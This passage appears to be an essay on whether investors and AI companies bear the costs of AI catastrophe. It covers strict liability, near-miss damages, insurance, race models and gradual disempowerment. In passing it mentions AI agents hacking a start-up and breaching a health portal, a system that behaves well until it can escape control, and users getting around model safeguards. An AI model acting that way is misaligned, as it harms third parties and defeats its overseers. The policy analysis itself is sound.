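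Expecting a state rescue further weakens investors' incentive to pay for safety. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that a government can't credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave disaster victims without relief. If the owners of the $1tn company expect the state to cover half their loss, the safety measure is worth $5bn to them instead of $10bn. The state can also help in less visible ways, such as emergency crews, cheap loans or a generous government contract after the accident.

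A government rescue doesn't always protect shareholders. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company, while the lenders lost nothing. Expecting that treatment gives shareholders no reason to worry less about a disaster, but it does reassure lenders, and lenders who feel safe won't ask for safety tests. It is also far from certain that an AI company would get help after a disaster it caused. In his later paper, Trout points out that the public might demand a crackdown instead, and that the state did rather little for the companies responsible for the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, although they relied on its emergency response.

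### The law and the insurance market in late 2026

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that people harmed by an AI system in the United States must generally prove that the company was negligent, and that the law leaves little room for punitive damages, which go beyond compensation in order to punish. Anthropic's prospectus raises other unsettled questions, such as whether an AI agent's actions count as a product or a service, and when they legally bind whoever deployed it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic caps its liability in its contracts but warns that the caps may not hold. The caps wouldn't bind a bystander, who never signed the contract. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has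 dismissed the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that developers, or the users who instruct the agents, would be liable.

New state laws deal with catastrophic risk directly but add little liability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The California act allows fines of up to $1m per violation, a ten-thousandth of the cost of the safety measure in the example, and neither act gives victims a new right to sue. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. It treats software as a product and makes producers pay for deaths, injuries and property damage caused by defects, whether or not they were at fault. Member states have to apply it from 9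 December 2026. Victims must still prove a defect, and the European Commission dropped a companion proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Insurance covers even less of the harm than the law does. In October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300m of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering whether to set aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophe might be uninsurable even by "the insurance industry in the aggregate". The company adds that it may fail to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

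Insurers have meanwhile prepared to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states. A filing only lets an insurer use an exclusion, and few insurers have used theirs so far. Older exclusions may matter more. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, categories that cover many of the ways an AI disaster might happen.

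Some insurers now sell policies written for AI, but these also have gaps. Some policies cover only a named model in its declared use. Others exclude any "black-box" system that the customer can't explain, which is a problem when Anthropic itself concedes that developers can't fully control what a model does.

### Four proposed remedies

In the $1tn example, the safety measure is worth $10bn to the owners and $200bn to other people, but the owners ignore the benefit to others. A remedy works to the extent that it makes the owners take that $200bn into account.

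| Remedy | What it adds to the owners' $10bn gain | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing | A company that survives and can pay |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Up to $200bn | Smaller accidents that usually come first |
| Compulsory insurance of $20bn | About $0.2bn | An insurer that can recognise a careful company |
| State insurance with risk-based fees | About $200bn | A roughly correct estimate of the risk |

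**Strict liability** is an old rule that makes people who carry out unusually dangerous activities pay for the injuries they cause, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers, which fall under this rule. For ordinary accidents, strict liability has an advantage over negligence because nobody has to prove in court what a careful AI developer would have done. The company knows more about its systems than any judge, and it can decide which precautions are worth the money.

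The rule adds no further deterrent once the damages exceed what the company can pay, as Weil accepts. In the same Noema essay, he imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Any award would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the system killed one million people or ten million.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a liability scheme modelled on the one for nuclear power. Developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophic AI events, including some near misses, and in return the law would cap what they owe. Making only developers liable makes it clear who has to pay, but the cap means they would not have to pay for any harm above it.

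Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He therefore proposes **punitive damages for near misses**. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have gone much worse, the court would make the company pay additional damages for the catastrophe it risked.

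Suppose the fault that might destroy the $1tn company has a 50% chance of first causing an accident with $100m of damage. A 2% chance of $20tn in harm to others is an expected harm of $400bn. The smaller accident happens only half the time, so the court has to award $800bn when it does. If the company had adopted the safety measure, the award would be $400bn. The measure therefore saves the owners $400bn half the time, or $200bn on average, which equals the benefit to other people that they used to ignore.

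The arithmetic is elegant, but it depends on frequent near misses. If the chance of the smaller accident falls below 40%, the right award is more than the company is worth, and the judgment-proof problem returns. Weil concedes that his scheme can deter only the kinds of large disaster that tend to have smaller, more likely versions. An AI system that behaves well until it can permanently escape control would cause no smaller accident for the courts to punish first.

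Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil replies that the size of the award should depend heavily on how closely the two are linked, so that a company pays the extra damages mainly for skipping precautions that would have reduced both. This is sensible, but it gives the jury another hard question. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked an AI start-up and breached an Australian health data portal, presumably the sort of incidents the scheme is meant to cover. Jurors would have to decide how likely the same fault was to cause something thousands of times worse, and specialists don't agree on that even roughly.

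In his paper on uninsurable risks, Trout objects that such awards may violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual harm, and $800bn for a $100m accident is 8,000 times. He adds that juries' estimates would vary wildly, and that a company might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. The last point seems the most damaging, because the scheme works only if companies expect the awards to track the risk.

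Compulsory insurance would turn a rare loss into a regular cost, because a careless company would pay a higher premium every year, even before any accident. It would have to be compulsory because a company that can't pay for a disaster has no reason to insure against one. The direct effect would be small, however. If the insurer covers $20bn, cutting the risk from 2% to 1% reduces a fair premium from $400m to $200m, and that saving wouldn't justify spending $10bn to reduce the risk.

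Trout's case for insurance rests more on what insurers do to reduce risk than on the premiums they charge. They inspect their customers, refuse the worst ones and sometimes pay for research that no single customer would fund, as US car insurers did when they set up an institute to crash-test vehicles. He recommends requiring AI developers to insure only against catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. Insuring themselves through a subsidiary would not meet the requirement. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the paper.

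The US nuclear industry gives Trout's argument mixed support. Plant operators have a mutual insurer that accepts only members of the industry's own inspection body, and the inspectors' findings affect what each operator pays. But operators already had liability insurance before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the inspection body and the mutual came only afterwards. Insurers also need past losses to set a price, and there have been no AI catastrophes. Trout hopes that work to prevent insurable disasters will also reduce the risk of uninsurable ones. Weil places much the same hope in near misses.

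**The state as insurer of last resort** would, under Trout's plan, charge developers a fee for every large training run, based on how likely the model is to cause a disaster. In the example, the fee would be $400bn without the safety measure and $200bn with it, so the owners would adopt the measure at once. They might also decide not to train the model, which would be the right decision if the model's benefits were worth less than the fee. Because the fee doesn't depend on a court acting after an accident, this is the only one of the four remedies that could work for a disaster that gave no warning and left no survivors.

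To estimate the risk, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward them through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. It pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted, which under certain assumptions makes honest answers the most profitable. The state could leave out a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research, with larger public top-ups for projects that many developers support.

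Even honest experts could all misjudge the risk. If they put it at 0.1% when it is really 2%, the fee will be a twentieth of what it should be, and there is no record of past disasters to check their estimates against. Governments have also set such fees crudely before. The fee for US nuclear plants depended on their maximum power output, so an operator could not lower its fee by running its plant more carefully. A legislature also seems unlikely to charge its most admired company $400bn based on a survey. A much smaller fee would still be better than none, since even a fee based on a risk of 0.1% would come to $20bn, and a company that halved the risk would save $10bn.

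Weil and others also disagree about how much to expect from liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung want it to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants it at the centre of AI governance because it directly addresses the risk that AI companies do not pay for. According to Harvard College (2026), where he presented his work, by February 2026 he had combined several of the remedies into one proposal. It includes strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous abilities.

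### What owners already pay for

Many people in business would reply that owners have more to fear than the courts. A company that harms the public also loses customers, and regulators may restrict what it sells. For an accident of moderate size, these losses can exceed the harm. If an AI agent does $5bn of damage and the company then loses $50bn in value because frightened customers leave, its owners lose ten times the cost of the damage and have, if anything, too much reason to be careful.

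The nuclear industry shows how strong this pressure can be. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. US operators had already realised after the Three Mile Island accident that they were "hostages of each other", a phrase Trout quotes, and had begun to police one another's safety. But they also cared about appearances, and when a lawsuit over that accident began to reveal embarrassing facts about the plant and its manufacturer, other operators pressed the two sides to settle. A shared reputation also leaves a smaller externality in place, because a careless company bears only part of the damage it does to the industry's reputation and its rivals bear the rest.

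Criminal law can punish people whom limited liability protects. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the eleven workers who died in the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster and agreed to pay $4bn in criminal penalties. Prosecutors can also charge managers personally, and a prison sentence takes as much time from a billionaire as from anyone else. But prosecutors usually have to prove that the manager knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it, which is difficult if no test revealed the fault.

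If the company survives an accident, these pressures make the owners' loss larger than the formula suggests. They add much less in the $1tn example, where the company has no customers left to lose and no money for a fine, though its managers might still fear prison. They add nothing after an extinction or a permanent loss of control. Customers, regulators and prosecutors all act after the harm, so they can deter an owner only if she will still have something to lose afterwards and someone will be able to take it. Rules that apply before release are different, because an inspector can stop a dangerous model before it harms anyone. But the caution then comes from the inspector's judgement and legal powers, and the owners' financial interest may well favour release.

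## The view that competition defeats even cautious investors

Investors might fund reckless AI even if they bore all of the harm themselves. Suppose 100 funds each have $10bn, which an AI disaster would wipe out. Financing a faster AI company earns a fund an extra $50m but raises the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The added risk costs the fund $10m on average, leaving an expected gain of $40m. If all 100 funds do this, the chance of disaster rises by ten percentage points, and each fund loses an expected $1bn to earn $50m. They would all be better off if none of them did it, but each gains by doing it, whatever the others do.

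On this view, investors' understanding of the danger doesn't help much. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), and he still runs a company that builds AI. David Hsu of the Wharton business school says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI". If one investor refuses, another may simply take their place, or a less scrupulous rival company may gain ground.

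### Two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70% chance of a profitable success and a 30% chance of disaster. The losing teams' safety levels don't change these odds.

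Each team in the model values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. An investor who owns shares in only one of the companies has an enmity close to 1 if the winner takes the whole market, because a rival's victory leaves her with nothing.

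Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. Skill can be anything from 0 to 1, so a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in skill. If both start with a safety of 0.8, a team that cuts its safety to 0.79 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and its AI is now one percentage point more likely to fail in those cases, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams make the cut, and they keep cutting until the gain has also fallen to 0.005. That happens at a safety of 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster has risen from 20% to 50%.

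The outcome is different when the teams know each other's skill. Suppose the first team has a skill of 0.7, the second has a skill of 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. If both are completely safe, the first team wins and the second gets 0.5 from its rival's success. The second team could do better by cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and winning. The first team then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and this continues until the first team's safety is down to 0.4. At that point, the second team would have to cut its safety below 0.2 to win, which would be worth no more to it than letting its rival win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

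So the better team wins, as it would have done without any cuts to safety, but now with a 60% chance of disaster. The teams get 0.4 and 0.2, instead of the 1 and 0.5 that complete safety would have given them.

In general, the leader's safety in this version is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5, the first team in the example could have been completely safe. The next table uses the paper's formulas to average over all the skill levels the teams might have.

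| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity ½ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity ½ | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, skill from 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The last row shows that the danger depends heavily on the technology. If skill can vary by four times as much as safety, a team gains little from cutting corners on safety and mostly doesn't. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If skill ranges from 0 to 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

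Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge can lead teams to take more risks, because a team may learn that it is weak or that a rival is right behind it. They suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge. Investors are well placed to arrange mergers and would gladly do so, since a company with fewer rivals keeps more of its profits. Through higher prices, customers would pay for some of the safety that mergers bring.

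The model shows that a disaster can be likely even when every team would lose from it and none has made a mistake. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how much speed a real company gains by skipping a precaution, and the model has only one finishing line and leaves out customers and regulators.

### Cheap computing for the careful company

Some investors try to escape the problem by giving money and computing power to the most responsible developer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies how safety changes when computing gets cheaper, either for every company or for only one.

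In their model, each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Performance decides who wins. A company with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times out of three. If there is a disaster, no company wins the prize and each suffers a further loss.

The model also includes a safety tax, which is the extra cost of an AI system that shares human values over an equally capable one that doesn't. The odds that a company avoids a disaster are proportional to

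*S*^α / *P*^θ

where *S* is the computing power it spends on safety, *P* is its system's performance, and α measures how well extra computing buys safety. The exponent θ is the strength of the tax. When it is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. Performance itself grows as a power β of the computing that the company spends on it.

Suppose α and β are both ½, and a company buys four times as much computing power but divides it as before. The first part of the formula doubles, and so does performance. If the odds of avoiding a disaster were 9 to 1, they change as follows:

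| Strength of the safety tax (θ) | New odds | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |

When the companies are identical, cheaper computing therefore makes the race safer if the tax is low and more dangerous if it is high. The effect reverses at θ = α/β, which is 1 in this example.

A discount on computing for one company can improve safety if it is enormous. Its rivals then have almost no chance, so the company can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap computing for safety. But the paper finds that a moderate discount for the more careful company often lowers safety. The less careful rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful company may not be able to make up for that with its own spending. Helping the less careful company can even be better, because an advantage in the race puts it under less pressure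 and the careful company won't sacrifice much safety to catch it.

The intuitive answer does hold when the difference in attitude is extreme. If one company thinks that safety is trivially easy, the discount should go to the other, but only in the version of the model where the winner alone can cause a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the game on a computer for many chosen values, and haven't proved that they hold in general. Companies in the model can't enter or leave the race, and they value safety only because they would lose the prize and more in a disaster. Anthropic's founders presumably care about more than that. Still, the investments in Anthropic look more like the moderate discount than the enormous one, because OpenAI and Google remain close to it in the race. Someone who buys Anthropic's shares to make AI safer has to consider how the money affects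 its rivals as well as how Anthropic uses it.

### Investors who own several rivals

An investor with shares in two competing companies has less reason to want one to overtake the other. In the race between teams with skills of 0.7 and 0.5, suppose the second team's owner also holds a stake in the first, and would get 80% as much from its victory as from her own team's. Her enmity is then 0.2, the same as the first team's lead, so the first team can be completely safe without risk of being overtaken.

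Some large investors do hold such stakes. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google trains its own models and has agreed to invest up to $40bn in Anthropic, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay about who could make Anthropic slow down. Nvidia sells chips to most AI developers and owns stakes in some of them.

But a minority stake doesn't change the incentives much. Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic and all of its own AI business. If victory would be worth the same to either company, Google's enmity is about 0.86. If Google is second in the example, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.23, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 77%.

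Owners also need a way to use their influence, but Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that index funds vote on directors and executive pay rather than on whether to train the next model.

The biggest part-owners also earn money from the race between AI companies, because they sell computing to the companies in it. A supplier may earn more from several companies competing hard than from a cautious leader with no rivals. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100bn over ten years on Amazon's cloud and chips, and $30bn on Microsoft's cloud. If it stopped training new models for a year, it might have trouble keeping those promises to Amazon and Microsoft, which are also its investors. According to the prospectus, as reported by NDTV Profit, the cloud companies might also favour their own models over Anthropic's in pricing or access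 to computing.

In one unusual case, a part-owner helped to stop a model. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive brought the White House a report that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. At least five other companies raised concerns, and the government's response led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. Amazon may have acted out of caution, but it also sells competing AI, and the government kept its evidence secret. No study seems to have measured whether shared ownership makes AI developers safer. A large effect would be surprising, because the stakes carry so little voting power.

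### A promise to pause, and a call to slow down

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required it to stop training more powerful models if they got ahead of its safeguards, even if its rivals didn't stop. The promise was weaker than many people thought, because the company kept the right to change it if other developers would not do the same. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. One of its executives said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy relies on regular risk reports, outside review in some cases and non-binding safety goals.

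A company that just wanted to drop its promise might have given the same reason. But GovAI, a research institute with no stake in Anthropic, largely agreed with the reasoning. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that GovAI thought an honest policy was better than a promise nobody would keep.

Investors showed no sign of minding when Anthropic dropped the pledge. The company raised $30bn at a valuation of $380bn that same month, and by late May its valuation was $965bn. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, had already lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The essay argues that customers and investors reward the caution they can see, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, but cannot reward restraint in a training decision.

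In June Anthropic said the world should be able to slow or pause development of the most powerful models. It wanted international coordination and a way to check that everyone had stopped, according to GSMinfo's *Anthropic закликає пригальмувати гонку ШІ, але лише за умови глобальної домовленості*. Anthropic admitted this would be hard, since training runs are easier to hide than nuclear sites and any developer would be tempted to continue in secret.

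On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI echoed him, according to the Los Angeles Times, as did the head of Google DeepMind, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. AI shares fell sharply, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

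That fall is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the race view. If investors felt trapped in a race they wanted to leave, they should have welcomed the news that the leading companies wanted a truce. They may instead have wanted the speed because it brings revenue sooner and sells more chips. Or they may have doubted the truce, or taken the call for one as a sign that AI was more dangerous than they had thought. A single market move can't show which of these explanations is right.

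Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the call. It said it wanted to slow down models that could fully automate AI research, not current ones. That distinction may be sensible, but it also let the company keep selling new products. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so the company can't skip many releases.

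Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, as Yeni Şafak reports. The company had delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft, and told investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Safety research also competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff. In a sample week in July, safety research received 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports.

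Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone. Apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic wants the whole industry to act together. He notes that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, the kind of development its chief executive most wants to slow. Anthropic would also have to keep paying its bills during a pause. It has already committed $895.4bn and may owe another $150bn to $175bn under arrangements with no fixed amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

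On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic did slow down alone. Amodei announced that it would postpone pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller experiments continued. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the safeguards weren't ready by January. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become.

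Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% that day. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the shares were being added to a group of global indices and some funds had to buy them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which reports the rise, is scornful of the announcement. It points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or can check when the training starts. It also argues that Anthropic had disclosed the same delay as a business risk in its prospectus a month earlier.

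Even so, the delay fits the race model fairly well. In that model, a leader can use its lead to work on safety, and Amodei says Anthropic has done that before. It held back its Mythos model from February to June and, by his account, probably gave up much of a several-month lead. But under the race model, a leader would not keep sacrificing speed for safety after losing its lead. Nobody has yet seen Anthropic without a lead and with a dangerous model ready to sell.

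### The case for staying in front

Amodei's main answer to the race view is what he calls a race to the top. A responsible company shows that a precaution is practical, and its rivals adopt it to avoid losing staff or customers. His second essay on pacing, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes how this works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

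If rivals copy good practice, a careful company can reduce the danger even when it finishes second. The model by Armstrong and colleagues omits this effect, and the losers' precautions make no difference in it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a decent example of such copying, since other developers wrote their own versions. But rivals can also copy a decision to weaken precautions, and GovAI warned in February that companies which had followed Anthropic's policy might also follow its decision to drop the pledge.

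Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set an example, it makes its rivals race too. The strategy works only if the example adds more safety than the extra competition removes. He thinks even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what is needed, in which case the strategy reduces safety overall. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place.

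Another answer is that safety doesn't always slow a company down. Buyers of self-driving cars want both capability and safety, and a developer that neglects either will lose the race. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, θ is then close to zero or negative, and even evenly matched rivals remain careful. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which language models became more helpful and less harmful at similar rates as they grew. Competition also led the travel agencies in Tsoy's model to spend more on safety.

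The effect of competition depends on the precaution. Competition encourages a developer to fix faults that customers notice, but not to leave a finished model unsold for four months or to delay training until the model can be protected from theft. Amodei's calls to slow down concern these latter precautions, which take time almost by definition.

Rivals abroad complicate any plan for restraint. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop, the developers with the weakest safeguards will take the lead, and many of those developers are beyond the reach of US law. The Chinese company Moonshot sells a model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones. If an investor forced an American company to stop for a year, a different company might win instead.

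But by the same estimate, a leader could pause for six weeks, a little over a third of its four-month lead, and still be ahead. A much longer pause would need an agreement that includes the Chinese developers, and investors can't sign one.

Such an agreement would also need inspections, which could reveal how close each company is to its rivals. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. In a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, which Jensen and colleagues summarise, publishing companies' abilities usually lowers the risk, except in a bitter race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. If the race to superintelligence is like that, the inspectors should probably confirm that each company has stopped but not tell the others how far it had got.

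## The view that controlled AI can reward investors and still harm society

An AI company could beat its competitors, keep control of its systems and still leave most people worse off. For example, its owners might use models that follow instructions exactly to replace every accountant in the country. People who take this view accept that investors want control, but doubt that control will do much for everyone else once the owners no longer need workers.

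### Who still needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and about 70% of output is household spending. A coffee company needs farmers and baristas to produce the coffee and customers with wages to buy it. People also steer the economy deliberately, through boycotts, strikes and votes. The dependence on people probably matters more, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

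Competition could gradually reduce this dependence. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments will decide faster than a rival whose managers check everything, so the rival has to copy it or lose business. Employers also have a reason to automate because they pay social security contributions for a clerk but not for a software agent. Firms stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, which makes those people less useful and automation more attractive. Wages may be a poor warning sign, because in a simple projection by Kulveit and colleagues they rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse before AI can do every task.

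A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. A government funded by oil, which political scientists call a rentier state, needs its citizens less and can often stay in power by sharing the money with the army and a few powerful families. Taxes on AI profits might also reduce a government's need for its citizens, and AI could replace the soldiers and police officers who now sometimes refuse orders.

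*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) names this problem after the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) summarises the argument that the incentive to invest in people falls when AI becomes the main source of production. If a country earned $500bn a year from data centres and $20bn from income tax, its government would lose little revenue if the schools got worse.

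But the resource curse has exceptions. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a fund for its citizens. This suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall, although Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their government still depended on them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind also assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because people who lose their jobs can still vote, and an electorate with 20% unemployment might choose a government that shuts down data centres. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. They add that if the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains economic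 power over them. Resistance could fail in these ways, but the tobacco companies eventually lost much of the argument over smoking.

Shareholders would profit from this process for a long time. In its milder form, people who own capital grow richer while AI systems make a growing share of decisions. In its extreme form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and markets move too fast for any human owner to follow. An investor might dislike that outcome, but she would collect her profits long before it, and her refusal to invest would hardly change it. Better technical control doesn't solve the problem, because the process can happen even if every system does what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

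### What happens to wages

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more of their income and earn better returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Capital has needed workers to use it, and a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As owners built up more capital, each additional piece therefore earned less and workers became more valuable. This kept the owners' share of income between about 20% and 40% in rich countries. Robots that can use the additional capital without workers would remove this limit, and in a fully automated economy nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

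Many people own very little capital. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, and the poorer half held about half of its wealth in property, mostly homes, which robot factories cannot use. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

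The gap could then keep growing. If two families reinvest everything they earn, one at 8% a year and the other at 10%, the second family's fortune will grow two and a half times as much as the first's over fifty years. Large investors often earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into private companies early. Private companies now hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Menlo Ventures' stake in Anthropic had grown about fourteenfold before ordinary savers could buy shares.

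Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that the owners' share of income can rise a long way without getting close to 100%. Wages shrink to nothing as a share of the economy only if people have no advantage left in any task, or if capital grows faster than wages forever. The second requires each new machine to earn enough to cover its own loss of value and reward the saver who paid for it. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year because better hardware replaces it, and savers want a 3% return, a new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes AI a better substitute for workers, but it also raises the return that machines must earn, because they become obsolete sooner.

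This is a good argument against a forecast of zero, but a very large change is still possible. Albrecht accepts that the owners' share might reach 70% or 80%. If the workers' share fell from 60% to 30% while output tripled, total pay would rise by half. People could then be better paid than today but have much less economic power, which is close to the milder future that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

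Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive tax on capital, agreed between countries so that owners can't avoid it by investing elsewhere. Albrecht thinks workers would end up paying it. Suppose savers want a return of 5% after tax and the government takes half. Machines then have to earn 10% before tax, so nobody builds the ones that would earn 8%. Workers have less equipment, and their wages fall. Even with an international agreement, owners could still spend their money instead of saving it. The objection is strongest while most people still work. It matters less in a fully automated economy, where hardly any wages remain, though the tax would still slow growth.

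In the same essay, Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about politics than Kulveit and colleagues. They expect redistribution to get easier as long as democracy lasts, because society would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to make them work hard. They also suggest that people who produce nothing might keep some power because they could still do a lot of damage, though that seems an unreliable basis for a political system.

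The forecast also depends on conditions that investors may take for granted. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz lists several, including that people remain the main owners of capital and that everyone respects private property for ever, however much one person owns. If either fails, today's shareholders could lose their wealth too.

### When society gains and investors don't

Even if nearly all income goes to capital, it may not go to the companies that build AI. Landowners or power companies could earn the profits instead, or competition could pass most of the benefits to customers.

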